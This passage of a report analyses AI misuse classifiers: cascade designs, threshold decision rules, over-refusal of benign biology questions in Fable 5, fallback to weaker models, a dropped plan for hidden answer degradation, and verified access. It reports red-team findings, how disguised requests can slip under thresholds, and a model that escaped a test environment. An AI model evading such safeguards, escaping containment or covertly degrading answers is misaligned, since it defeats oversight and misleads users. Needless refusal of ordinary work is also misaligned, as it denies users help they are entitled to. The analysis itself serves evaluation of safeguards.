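Most of the saving follows from the compute formula. The probe uses almost no compute, so with the external classifier still at 3 units, the average is about 0.055 × 3 = 0.165 units. The earlier cascade used 1.3 units, roughly eight times as much, which is consistent with the eightfold reduction that Cunningham and colleagues report. They compare their four designs as follows.

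| Design | Computing cost, with the oldest design at 100 | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Share of production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.01871 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.00885 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two language models | 27.8 | 0.00878 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and external classifier | 3.5 | 0.00505 | 0.050% |

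The design explains the large fall in compute. The refusal rate improved less than the paper's headline comparison suggests. Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% in the 2025 paper, but their own rebuilt version of the older design had a rate of only 0.073%. Adding the probe also raised refusals slightly, from 0.036% to 0.050%.

The robustness column is the least certain. Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system, with rewards of up to $35,000. They made about 198,000 attempts and found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours. No red-teamer got the system to answer all eight questions with at least half the unguarded model's detail. This is a good result, but the number of vulnerabilities found is small in every round. If the final system were as easy to break as the oldest one, red-teamers would find three or four vulnerabilities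 on average in 198,000 attempts, but they would still find one or none more than a tenth of the time. Anthropic had also replaced half of the questions and changed the rewards since the earlier rounds, which makes the results harder to compare.

A bounty programme can miss jailbreaks that more determined people would find. Nobody in the programme found a universal jailbreak for the cascade of two language models either, but expert red-teamers outside it then found several, with considerable effort and automated tools.

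Anthropic's classifiers have not always screened all traffic. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company's blocking classifiers for biological weapons did not run on its human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. Roughly 50,000 people had access to these platforms, where they generated about 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, often with screening that Anthropic judged too weak to stop even less capable attackers.

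Anthropic's launch announcement for Fable 5, quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, describes the model's classifiers as an extension of this work with extra coverage. The general method probably carries over to Fable 5, but the figures may not, because Cunningham and colleagues measured them on Sonnet 4.5 traffic with rules about weapons, and Fable 5's rules cover far more ordinary work.

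### OpenAI's topic filter and reasoning monitor

OpenAI developed a different cascade for biology. *OpenAI adds threat filter to its smartest models* (Gülen, 2025) reported that in April 2025 the company introduced what it called a "safety-focused reasoning monitor" for its o3 and o4-mini models, covering prompts about biological and chemical threats. A reasoning model works through a problem in writing before it answers, so it is slower and more expensive than an ordinary classifier.

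OpenAI expanded its safeguards that July with ChatGPT agent, a model that can browse the web and carry out tasks. It was the first model OpenAI classed as having "High" capability in biology. The company had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm, but it applied the safeguards as a precaution. *GPT Agent is standing by* quotes a company statement saying that these included "always-on classifiers and reasoning monitors".

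OpenAI described a two-stage monitor in its system cards for ChatGPT agent, in July, and GPT-5, in August. A fast classifier checks whether the content is related to biology. If it is, a reasoning model places it in a taxonomy of biological threats. The monitor produces a category from a risk table, whereas Anthropic's external classifier produces a score. A category lets a developer respond differently to different kinds of biology. The categories may also be easier to revise, since a reasoning model can read new definitions, while a trained classifier generally needs new examples.

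Cunningham and colleagues point out that OpenAI's low-compute first check detects a topic, while theirs detects jailbreak attempts. A small model can do OpenAI's check because a topic is easier to recognise than bad intent. However, that check sends every biology question, including school homework, to the monitor that uses more compute.

The compute required depends heavily on who uses the product. Suppose again that the topic filter uses 1 unit of compute per request and the second check uses 20. If 2% of a general chatbot's traffic concerns biology, the average is 1.4 units per request. At a biotechnology company where the share is 80%, the average is 17 units, so the topic filter saves little. A check for suspicious requests could let most of that company's routine work pass, but only if it can distinguish routine work from dangerous work, which is harder than recognizing the topic.

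OpenAI published some test results for the 2025 safeguards. An outside review, *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, notes that the monitor scored 84% on one set of test cases. The model's own training prevented bad outputs for 88% and 97% of inputs on two other sets. The reviewer considered both safeguards moderately robust but thought sophisticated users might have more success against them. Because the test sets differ, the figures don't show whether the monitor or the training was stronger.

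OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (March 2026) describes the model's overall safety approach as similar to that for earlier models in the GPT-5 series. The main addition was a set of protections against cybersecurity misuse that OpenAI had first developed for GPT-5.3 Codex. GPT-5.4 Thinking was the company's first general-purpose model with safeguards for "High" capability in cybersecurity.

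### Assessment after the answer

All these classifiers have to work while a user waits, but Anthropic's self-assessment doesn't, because Claude reviews each conversation just after responding. The self-assessment runs on a large part of Claude's traffic, and users don't see the results, according to BusinessToday's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity*.

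Much like the probe, the method needs little extra computation because it reuses the results of processing the conversation, which are still in a temporary store called the KV cache when Claude finishes an answer. A separate classifier would have to process the whole conversation again, but Claude only needs to read one short instruction and write a reply. The reply takes about ten tokens and the method adds less than 2% to computing costs, according to the Chinese news report *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审* (凤凰网, 2026).

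Anthropic trained Claude for this in two steps. In the first step, a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, applied the full safety rules to conversations and wrote sample assessments, and Claude learned to produce similar ones. Anthropic excluded the conversations from the training signal so that Claude would learn to assess harmful requests without learning to imitate them. In the second step, Claude trained in simulated settings and received a score on six points, including the format, the type of harm, and how close its priority rating came to the stronger model's.

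Larger models are much better at detecting harmful conversations. 凤凰网 reports a test of four model sizes, each set to wrongly flag 1% of harmless conversations. The smallest caught about 16% of the harmful conversations and the largest caught 96%. Anthropic also removed all examples of cyberattacks or financial fraud from the training data. Claude still recognised them with hardly any loss, and caught at least 80% of the fraud. This suggests that Claude had learned a general concept of harm and not just the categories in its training data, which would help it detect crimes that no one has listed.

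Self-assessment does poorly as a live filter. In Anthropic's test, it reduced attackers' success rate only from 79% to 54%. Attackers can see when a request is blocked, so they can change it and try again until something works. Anthropic instead keeps the assessment hidden, so attackers don't get that signal. It groups the flags by organisation every night and refers accounts with several serious flags in one day to its safety team.

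Grouping also makes individual errors less important. One mistaken flag on a novelist's account has little effect, but a hundred flags on one company's account probably indicate a real problem. In one investigation, Anthropic found more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse from a single business customer and sent evidence to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. In September, the system led Anthropic to a group that was using Claude Code to automate romance and investment scams.

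The 78% detection figure that Zhang and colleagues report for Fable 5 is harder to interpret because it measures agreement with a stronger classifier, not accuracy. Suppose 1,000 conversations are harmful and the stronger classifier catches 700 of them. Self-assessment that flags 78% of those 700 catches 546. It might also catch all of the other 300, or none, so its true detection rate could be from about 55% to 85%.

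The 1% false positive rate has the same problem. Self-assessment might flag a harmful conversation that the stronger classifier missed, and the comparison would count this as a false positive. This probably happens sometimes, since Anthropic says that self-assessment has uncovered misuse that its other methods did not. On the other hand, Claude learned the task from a stronger model that was following Anthropic's rules. If the comparison classifier uses similar rules, the two may often make the same mistakes, which the comparison would count as agreement.

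To measure accuracy directly, Anthropic would need people to judge a sample of conversations, including some that neither system flagged. The sample would have to be very large, because if one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, reviewers who read 10,000 at random would find about one.

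## Where the blocking line is set

A classifier's score reflects how likely an exchange is to be harmful, but where a developer should set the blocking line, or threshold, also depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. A developer might accept a 2% chance that an answer helps someone write a rude message, but not a 2% chance that it helps someone build a weapon.

### From a score to a decision

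A simple rule from decision theory gives the position of the line. Let p be the probability that a request is harmful, B the cost of blocking a harmless request, and M the cost of missing a harmful one. Blocking is a mistake only if the request is harmless, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × B. Allowing is a mistake only if the request is harmful, so its expected cost is p × M. Blocking is therefore the better choice when:

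p × M > (1 − p) × B

Adding p × B to both sides gives p × (B + M) > B, so the developer should block when:

p > B / (B + M)

If missing a harmful request is as bad as blocking a harmless one, the line is at a 50% chance of harm. If a miss is a thousand times as bad as a needless block, the line drops to 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. The developer should then block even a request that has a 99.8% chance of being harmless.

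Neither B nor M is easy to measure. B includes the user's lost time and the customers who leave, though it is smaller if a less capable model answers in place of a refusal. M should include only the extra harm that the answer makes possible. If an attacker could get the same help from a model that anyone can download, M is small, which is why Anthropic's July categories treat flaws that other models can find as low risk.

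The rule also explains why the first stage of a cascade has a low threshold. A mistaken flag there only uses the computing power for a second check, so B is tiny.

A classifier's score can differ from p. Suppose a developer trains a classifier on equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples, and a request scores 0.9. In the training data, requests with that score are nine times as likely to be harmful as harmless. But if only one live request in 10,000 is harmful, the odds that this one is harmful are 9 × 1/9,999, and p is about 0.09%. If M is a thousand times B, the blocking line is at a score of about 0.91, so this request falls just below it and the developer should let it through.

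In this example, a threshold of 0.91 is stricter than it may look, because it blocks requests with only a 0.1% chance of being harmful. The right threshold also depends on the traffic. If attacks doubled the share of harmful requests to one in 5,000, a request with the same score of 0.9 would have about a 0.18% chance of being harmful, and the developer should block it.

### Rare harm and mistaken flags

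Because harmful requests are rare, most of the requests that even a good classifier flags are harmless. If 100 of a million requests are harmful, a classifier that catches 95 of them and has a 1% false positive rate also flags 9,999 harmless requests.

The classifier may still be worth running. If a needless block does one unit of harm and a miss does 1,000, the classifier prevents 95,000 units of harm and imposes 9,999 on harmless users. If a miss does only 100 units of harm, the classifier prevents 9,500, slightly less than it imposes.

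The developer can also move the threshold. The table below gives invented results for one classifier at three thresholds, with the total harm per million requests from misses and needless blocks.

| Setting | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests blocked | Total cost if a miss costs 100 | Total cost if a miss costs 1,000 | Total cost if a miss costs 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No blocking | 100 | 0 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 10,000,000 |
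| High threshold | 20 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 21,000 | 2,001,000 |
| Middle threshold | 5 | 9,999 | 10,499 | 14,999 | 509,999 |
| Low threshold | 1 | 49,995 | 50,095 | 50,995 | 149,995 |

The best threshold drops from high to middle to low as missing a harmful request becomes worse relative to blocking a harmless one. Moving from the middle threshold to the low one catches four more harmful requests and blocks another 39,996 harmless ones. Only one in 10,000 of these extra blocked requests is harmful, so the move makes sense only if a miss is more than 9,999 times as bad as a needless block.

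Reasonable people can agree on a classifier's error rates and still disagree about whether it is too strict. They may agree that it blocks 10,000 harmless requests for every harmful one it catches, but disagree about how much damage that one request would do.

### The safety margin

Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that it knows are probably harmless. These requests fall in what it calls the "safety margin", which runs from the blocking threshold up to a 50% probability that the request is harmful. A request must look very clearly safe to avoid the margin, and lowering the threshold makes the margin wider.

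For Fable 5, Anthropic made the cybersecurity margin much larger than in any earlier launch. It expected the extra blocks to frustrate users but accepted this so that it could make the model's other abilities widely available. The model's cyber abilities were another reason, since a missed harmful request could help an attacker much more than it would on an older model.

The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks. Suppose a request for an exploit normally scores 0.9, and a disguise lowers the score to 0.6. A threshold of 0.7 would let the disguised request through, while a threshold of 0.5 would still stop it. Anthropic says that many jailbreaks are narrow, and that a minor one may get a user into the margin but not to the dangerous requests beyond it. However, a disguise that lowered the score to 0.1 would defeat either threshold.

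The margin also depends on whether users can see a block. Anthropic had planned to secretly weaken answers about building language models. When it abandoned the plan, it explained that it had wanted secrecy because people can probe a visible safeguard, so the safeguard has to be robust, which takes time to get right (quoted in Willison, 2026). It said a hidden safeguard can have a narrower target and very few false positives. Anthropic concluded that secrecy had been the wrong tradeoff, but its reasoning implies that a visible safeguard will needlessly block honest users somewhat more often, at least until the classifier improves.

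A developer can change the size of the margin without changing the risk table. Anthropic's table, for example, classifies scanning publicly accessible systems as low-risk dual use. Fable 5 would answer most such requests if the margin were narrow, but many would go to Opus 4.8 if it were wide. Anthropic says the low-risk category overlaps considerably with the margin, so a user can't tell from the table whether Fable 5 will answer a particular low-risk request.

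This flexibility is useful when a company must react quickly, because it can adjust a threshold without debating what counts as penetration testing. But a threshold is much less visible than a published list. Anyone comparing two versions of the list would notice if Anthropic moved an activity from benign to prohibited, whereas users would only see more blocks if it lowered the threshold, and they might blame a bad classifier.

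The margin, the table and the classifier can also change together. Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 because the model had stronger cyber abilities, but reported fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch. This is possible because Anthropic had started to allow vulnerability discovery in source code, and a classifier that better separates harmless from harmful requests makes fewer mistakes at any given level of caution. Fable 5.1's safeguards were still more likely to trigger than those of Opus 5.

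### What the margin cost users

In Fable 5's first days, its classifiers flagged many harmless questions, including "What is protein?" Silicon Canals lists flagged questions about mRNA vaccines, prions (misfolded proteins that cause disease) and the basic mechanisms of cancer. *It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* (Claburn, 2026) describes a complaint from a user who wanted help editing an application security architect's résumé. Derya Unutmaz, an immunologist, wrote that the word "cancer" alone triggered a flag.

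Mike Famulare is a scientist at the Institute for Disease Modeling, part of the Gates Foundation. In a bug report that Claburn quotes, he wrote that Claude Code switched him to Opus 4.8 on the first turn of essentially every session. In one session, according to Famulare, this happened when he had typed only "hello!" and Claude Code had not read any files or made any tool calls.

Even when the user types only a greeting, Claude Code also sends a fixed set of instructions, descriptions of the available tools and any standing notes from the user, according to Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code*. The classifiers check all of this text. Anthropic's *Model configuration* warns that the surrounding material can trigger a fallback on the first request of a session, for instance when a project folder contains work on security or biology. Something similar may have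 happened to Famulare, although he reported that no project content was involved.

Users can test for this by starting Claude Code in a "safe mode" that leaves out their notes and added tools. The test is incomplete, because Claude Code still sends directory names and the status of the user's files. A biologist whose folder is named after a virus might trigger the classifier before asking anything.

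*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a small test by an unnamed author in June, was more systematic. The tester took 120 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a public collection of exam questions widely used to test language models, and put each one to Fable 5 through Claude Code. The classifiers blocked 43. Opus 4.8, tested the same way, answered all 120.

The blocks were concentrated in a few subjects. Fable 5's classifiers blocked all 15 questions on high-school biology, 11 of 15 on virology, nine of 15 on college chemistry and eight of 15 on college medicine. One of the blocked questions was about natural selection in giraffes. The classifiers blocked none of the 45 questions on mathematics, philosophy and econometrics, and none of the 15 on computer security. Claude Code's fixed instructions can't have caused the blocks by themselves, because the same instructions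 accompanied the mathematics questions.

The tester's overall figure of 36% depends on the choice of subjects. A test with only school biology would have given 100%, and one with only mathematics would have given zero. School biology was also blocked more often than virology, but with 15 questions in each subject, that difference could be chance. There is stronger evidence that the classifiers responded to biology as a subject and hardly distinguished coursework from research, which is expected given Anthropic's decision to block almost all biology.

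The mix of work also explains why other measurements came out lower. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, saw Fable 5 fall back on roughly 8% of the tasks in its main index, mostly on science questions. Anthropic's launch figure was under 5% of sessions. An average like that can hide large differences between users. If everyone used the model equally often, and 4% of users met a block in every session while the rest met none, the average would be 4%, but the model would be almost useless to the users who were blocked.

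Dianne Na Penn, a product head at Anthropic, told Fortune (2026) around the launch that the company knew its safeguards would block some benign requests at first and was working on improvements. A day later, according to Claburn, a spokesperson acknowledged that the safeguards were too stringent. Cyber users then faced more needless blocks for a while, because the classifier Anthropic retrained after a report from Amazon flagged more routine coding and debugging.

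### The biology revision of August 2026

Anthropic announced a revised biology classifier for Fable 5 on 7 August, a substantial change for biology users. The company had spent several weeks rewriting the constitution, with comments from internal and external experts, before it retrained the classifier.

The revision mostly unblocked everyday medical and educational questions, while dual-use research questions still triggered a fallback, by then to Opus 5. By September, Anthropic was listing biology among the areas with its lowest false positive rates. Those rates presumably measure errors against the revised rules, which treat blocking a virologist's dual-use question as correct.

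The 85% drop that Anthropic reported in August covered all biology-related fallbacks. A month later, when it released Fable 5.1, Anthropic said that the safeguards fired 85% less often on benign requests about elementary biology and medicine. This second measure is narrower and excludes correct blocks on dangerous requests, which the first includes. The two figures could match if nearly all the original fallbacks were on harmless elementary questions, but one of the descriptions may be imprecise.

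Neither figure measures how many harmful requests the new classifier misses. Anthropic said in its August announcement that it had verified that the classifier would still "generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research content, but it gave no miss rate for the old version or the new one.

The missing number matters because a developer can cut fallbacks by 85% just by raising the threshold. Suppose the old classifier produced 1,000 biology fallbacks and the new one produces 150, letting 850 more requests through. If a miss does 1,000 times as much harm as a needless block, the change is worthwhile only if fewer than about one in 1,000 of the released requests is harmful. If a miss does 100,000 times as much harm, the limit is about one in 100,000. Fallback counts can't show whether Anthropic met either limit. Anthropic would have to run both classifiers on requests already known to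 be harmful and report the share that each one missed.

Much of the reduction probably came with little loss of safety. The original rule covered almost the whole subject, including questions that any textbook answers, and allowing those should let through very few dangerous requests. Anthropic also says the new classifier is better at telling benign questions from dual-use ones. The risk is greater near the new boundary, where a clinical question may closely resemble a research question and a skilled attacker could disguise one as the other.

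### Who pays for caution

Anthropic's case for strict biology safeguards depends on a very high M. The company says Fable 5 outperforms experts on some complex biological tasks and could significantly help someone trying to build a weapon. It cites a 2026 assessment by US intelligence agencies that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. Sophisticated attackers also know how to make dangerous work look like ordinary research, so a harmless-looking request is weaker evidence of good intentions than it would be if attackers were careless.

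If a miss in biology does a million times as much harm as a needless block, the line falls to about a one-in-a-million chance that a request is dangerous. A crude classifier may not be able to show that even a homework question is that safe, so blocking nearly everything in biology becomes defensible. Anthropic says its alternative was to withhold Fable 5 from everyone for weeks or months while it improved the classifier. Releasing the model without biology instead gave programmers a better model and left biologists no worse off than before.

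The weakness of this argument is that a large enough M can justify almost any amount of blocking, and outsiders have no good way to check the estimate. Critics can reasonably ask how much more dangerous Fable 5 would make an attacker than models already available to everyone would, and they can point out that B is not always small.

In *The safety penalty*, written for the security company Cisco Talos, Bianco (2026) argues that every refusal makes an analyst do the work by hand, which wastes time that a team can't spare during an attack. Attackers avoid refusals by choosing models with few restrictions or by stripping the safety training out of a downloadable one. Bianco thinks these models are now nearly as capable as the restricted ones, so defenders get less in return for putting up with refusals.

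Bianco's main example is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An unreleased OpenAI model had escaped from a test environment and compromised its systems. When Hugging Face asked its usual cloud model to help investigate, the model refused. The team switched to GLM-5.2, a downloadable model, and lost time. Bianco notes that Hugging Face runs such models as its business, and that most organisations could not have switched so easily. He doesn't name the model that refused or say whether a classifier or the model's own training caused the refusal, so the case shows that a needless block can delay an investigation, but not how often Fable 5 causes one.

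In an emergency like this, the harm from a needless block can include the damage an intruder does while the defenders are delayed. If that makes B 50 times its usual value and M stays at 1,000 times the usual B, the line rises from 0.1% to 50/1,050, or nearly 5%. A single threshold for all users will therefore be too strict for the analyst in the middle of an attack or too lenient for everyone else.

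Bianco's argument is strongest for work that many models can do, such as explaining how a known piece of malware operates. Blocking that work protects almost nobody, and Anthropic's July table classes malware reverse engineering as benign. The argument is weaker for finding and exploiting flaws that only the most capable models can find. An attacker can't get that help from a less capable downloadable model, so failing to block a malicious request still does serious harm, however inconvenient the blocks are for defenders.

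Bianco advises security teams to track how often their models refuse and to keep another model ready. Joseph Perla, the founder of a company whose users rely on Claude, said they were looking to depend on it less, partly because of the interventions, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). If defenders move to models without safeguards, the developer also loses the chance to monitor their use of AI models.

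Vetting users lets a developer block less legitimate professional work without treating misuse as less serious, because it lowers p. In the earlier example, one request in 10,000 was harmful, so a score of 0.9 meant a probability of about 0.09%. Among vetted researchers, the share might be one in a million, and the same score would mean a probability of about 0.0009%, far below the line. The developer could then allow much more of their work with the same values of B and M.

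Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program, developed with the US government, gives approved scientists access to Mythos 5.1. The program had enrolled its first participants by the start of September. Only certain US organisations could use Mythos 5.1 at that point, so a vaccine researcher in another country still had to use an Opus model.

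## What happens to a flagged request

When a classifier flags a request, the developer still has to decide what the person who sent it will get. Suppose someone asks a model to write an exploit for a flaw in a web server. The developer could:

- refuse, so that the person gets only a short explanation;
- stop the answer partway, if the classifier flags the reply while the model is writing it;
- fall back, by passing the request to a less capable model;
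- give a less detailed answer, such as one that explains how to repair the flaw but contains no attack code;
- invite the person to apply for verified access, which may allow exploit development for professional testers;
- answer as usual and review the account later.

A developer can combine several of these responses to a flagged request. For example, if Fable 5 blocks a consultant's request, Opus 4.8 answers it instead, her company can apply for access to Mythos, and Anthropic may review the conversation afterwards.

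Anthropic chose fallback for Fable 5 because it considers an answer from Opus a far better experience than an outright refusal. Fallback also makes broad classifiers easier to justify. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a needless refusal, refusing is justified when the chance of harm is above about 0.1%. If a needless fallback is only a fifth as bad as a needless refusal, the threshold drops to about 0.02%.

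### One request through Fable 5's fallback

In Anthropic's own apps, Claude automatically switches models when a request is flagged. If a user turns this off, the conversation pauses instead until they edit the message or send it to another model.

Other companies build products that send requests to Claude through Anthropic's API, and they have to arrange the fallback themselves. Suppose the consultant uses one of their coding tools, and the classifier flags her request before Fable 5 has written anything. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, the API returns an empty reply with the stop reason "refusal", the category "cyber" and a short explanation. This is technically a successful response, so a company that only monitors errors won't notice the refusal.

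If the company has not set up a fallback, the consultant gets no answer. If it has chosen the default fallback, the API sends the same request to the model Anthropic recommends for that category, here Opus 4.8. The company can instead name up to three models for the API to try in order. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026) warn in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* that no setting covers a whole account, so every request must specify the fallback, including those from retry buttons and from any extra agents the tool runs. Even then, the consultant gets a refusal if Opus 4.8 is overloaded.

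The API's reply includes the name of the model that wrote it and marks where one model took over from another. Anthropic describes fallbacks as visible for this reason, but here the information goes to the company's software, and the consultant sees it only if the company chooses to show it. Researchers who test models also need the label, or they may credit Fable 5 with answers from Opus. Inspect, a testing tool from UK AISI (the British government's AI Security Institute), counts fallbacks so that researchers can identify the affected answers.

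The flagged request stays in the conversation, so Fable 5's classifiers would probably flag the next turn too. The API therefore tries to send later turns straight to Opus for about an hour, and Anthropic's apps stay on Opus until the user switches back. If the flag comes on the second turn of a 20-turn conversation, Opus may write 19 of the 20 replies, including replies to harmless questions. When several agents share a task, only the agent that received the refusal changes models.

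A classifier can also flag an answer that Fable 5 has already begun. If the tool displays text as it arrives, the consultant keeps what she has read and Opus continues from there. If the tool waits for the complete reply, the API leaves out the unfinished text and Opus starts again. Without a fallback, the answer ends, and Anthropic tells developers to discard the fragment. According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, the company has stopped answers midway since its Claude 4 models.

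### Who pays for a refusal

In June 2026, Anthropic did not charge for refusals that came before any output, according to an earlier version of its *Refusals and fallback*. By September, it charged for these refusals in three categories: biology, frontier language-model development, and attempts to extract the model's reasoning. Anthropic says the charge disrupts large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards, and that it chose the categories with the fewest false positives. Cybersecurity refusals that come before any output are still free, so the consultant pays only for the answer from Opus 4.8.

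The charge for a refused request depends on its length, so a legitimate user can pay more per refusal than an attacker. At Fable 5's launch price of $10 per million input tokens, a biologist who attaches 100,000 tokens of research papers to her question would pay about $1 for a refusal, and then pay for Opus 5's answer. An attacker who sends 10,000 requests of 400 tokens each would pay about $40 in total. That is unlikely to deter a well-funded group, though attacks that use long documents would cost more.

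Anthropic refunds one cost of switching from Fable 5 to Opus. The API stores a processed copy of a conversation so the model doesn't have to reprocess it all, but Opus can't use the copy made for Fable 5. Under the scheme in Anthropic's *Fallback credit*, the customer pays as though the conversation had been with Opus from the start.

### Which model answers now

The basic process stayed the same through Fable 5.1 and 5.2, but Anthropic changed the model that answers biology requests.

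| Model the user chose | Who answers flagged cybersecurity requests | Who answers flagged biology requests |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 at launch, June 2026 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 |
| Fable 5 and 5.1, October 2026 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 |
| Fable 5.2, November 2026 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 |
| Opus 5 | Opus 4.8 | No fallback |
| Opus 5.5 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 |

Anthropic handles suspected distillation differently. At launch, it planned to have Opus 4.8 handle requests suspected of trying to copy Fable 5. Its current developer documentation recommends no fallback for requests that try to extract a model's reasoning, and Opus 5 and 5.5 block them outright. Anthropic probably wants to protect its weaker models' reasoning too, since a rival could also learn from it.

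### How often fallback happens

The launch figure of less than 5% of sessions matches Anthropic's other statement that more than 95% of sessions involved no fallback. Both figures cover the classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation. They probably exclude requests about developing language models, because Anthropic then planned to weaken those answers without a fallback. A report with a very different share may include that safeguard or cover a different mix of work. Artificial Analysis, which tested a different mix, found fallbacks on roughly 8% of its tasks.

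Anthropic's later figures are reductions. In early testing across its main apps, Fable 5.2 produced about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1, according to Help Net Security. Cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%. If nearly all blocks were in these two areas, about three-quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks concerned cybersecurity, because:

0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 40% = 55%

On the same assumption, cybersecurity would still account for about two-thirds of the blocks on Fable 5.2.

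These reductions don't tell us the new share of sessions with a fallback. A session that goes from ten blocks to four has 60% fewer blocks but still counts as a session with a fallback. The rate also changed several times between June and November, as Anthropic retrained its cyber classifier, narrowed the biology rules and released Fable 5.1. The launch figure is therefore best read as describing Fable 5 in June.

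### What fallback assumes

A refusal gives an attacker nothing, however capable the model is. If the request falls back to a weaker model instead, the attacker still gets an answer, so the weaker model must be safe on the requests that the classifier flagged.

Flagged requests are much more likely to be harmful than typical requests. In the earlier invented example, a classifier flagged 10,089 of a million requests, of which 90 were harmful. About 0.9% of the requests reaching the fallback model would be harmful, compared with 0.01% of all traffic. A developer who tested the fallback model only on ordinary traffic would underestimate how often it receives harmful requests by a factor of almost 90.

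Anthropic relies partly on the fallback model's own safeguards and partly on the model's limited abilities, which Anthropic has to check separately for each subject. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, Opus 5 is better at biology than Opus 4.8 but less capable than Fable 5 at long research projects that could lead to significant risk. Anthropic therefore gives Opus 5 biology safeguards similar to Opus 4.8's and uses it for the biology requests that Fable 5 can't answer.

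Anthropic made a different decision for cybersecurity, keeping Opus 4.8 as Fable 5's fallback because Opus 5 has its own classifiers for exploit generation and penetration testing, which pass flagged requests to Opus 4.8. Opus 5.5 is more capable in biology than Opus 5, and Anthropic gave it biology classifiers similar to Fable 5's, so a newer Opus model can't simply replace an older one as the fallback.

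Changing the fallback model changes how much protection a block provides, even if the risk table and the classifier stay the same. When Opus 5 replaced Opus 4.8 as the fallback, a virologist with a blocked question could expect a better answer, but so could someone trying to make a virus more dangerous. Fallback withholds only the extra help that Fable 5 could give beyond what the fallback model provides. Anthropic says that Opus 5 cannot help a malicious user as much as Fable 5 can, but this leaves open how much help Opus 5 gives.

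Keeping an old fallback model also has a drawback. When a penetration tester's request to Fable 5.2 is blocked, Opus 4.8 still answers it, as it did in June. Each time Anthropic improves Fable, the switch to Opus means a larger drop in capability for her.

### The dispute over hidden degradation

Anthropic at first planned to lower the quality of answers to requests "targeting frontier LLM development", rather than refuse them or use a fallback. It announced this on page 13 of the system card for Fable 5, released on 9 June 2026, and said it would "not be visible to the user". Understanding AI inferred that Anthropic feared rivals, especially in China, would use Claude to build competing models.

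The AI researcher Nathan Lambert called the plan "appalling". Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, called it "shockingly hostile". Anthropic switched to a visible fallback late Wednesday evening. Constellation Research thought the change would not satisfy everyone but was at least more transparent.

Anthropic argued for secrecy on the grounds that people can't probe a safeguard they don't see. The argument was serious, since someone who gets a plausible but weaker answer may not realise there is a safeguard to get around. Anthropic hides the results of Claude's self-assessment for a similar reason. Unlike the June plan, which would have made the answer worse, self-assessment leaves it unchanged.

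Critics worried that the plan would stop academics from testing the model properly or using it for public-interest research. A researcher might have unknowingly published the weakened version of Fable 5's score on a machine-learning task. An engineer might have spent days looking for a fault in her own work. Neither could have reported a false positive, although Anthropic relies on such reports to improve its classifiers.

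The secrecy also affected people outside the restricted category. Lambert wrote that a model that becomes less intelligent without notifying him is "categorically misaligned". Users could not have told a deliberately weakened answer from an ordinary poor one, so anyone who got a poor answer would have had some reason to suspect it was deliberate, however few requests Anthropic targeted.

Secrecy might also have been least effective against its intended targets. A rival laboratory running many similar tasks could have noticed unexpectedly weak results, while a student with one project probably could not have. Visible fallback withholds the same abilities without misleading anyone. It makes the safeguard easier to probe, but that seems less harmful than giving users reason to doubt every answer.

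Anthropic also limited Fable 5.2 itself. Help Net Security reports that during training the company held back gains in some skills that could speed up AI development, such as improving language-model architectures. It kept those skills roughly at the level of Opus 5.5 and said so publicly. The limit applies to all users, so it doesn't depend on a classifier correctly identifying who is building a rival.

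### Verified access

Fallback applies equally to penetration testers and criminals. Developers use access tiers to tell them apart, applying different safeguards to users they have vetted.

The first users of Mythos 5 were members of Project Glasswing, which Anthropic runs with the US government. Anthropic had just expanded the programme from about 50 organisations to roughly 200, in more than 15 countries, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026). Other organisations can now apply through Anthropic's two verification programmes.

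Anthropic can lift safeguards in one field and keep them in another. Its June plan for biology researchers removed the biology and chemistry classifiers but left the cyber classifiers in place. If someone stole a vaccine researcher's login, they still couldn't use it to get help with hacking.

The product someone uses can also provide some context. Enterprise customers outside the cyber program can use Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security, which scans code for flaws and tracks whether the customer has fixed them. Someone using a tool built for repairs is more likely to be a defender than someone who asks an open-ended chatbot for an exploit. But using the tool doesn't by itself show that the customer owns the code.

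OpenAI also limits access to the cyber abilities of GPT-6 Astra and plans to widen access through its Daybreak programme. It has a specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, which can find and exploit security flaws, according to a headline in Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*.

Verification can establish that an organisation exists, that an applicant works there and that its business gives it a legitimate reason to ask, but not what an employee intends with a particular request or whether the person typing is the employee. Approved accounts are few, but each is worth more to an attacker than an ordinary account because some of the most important classifiers are already switched off. If 200 organisations each had 50 approved users, and criminals stole one login in 10,000 each year, they would gain one such account a year on average.

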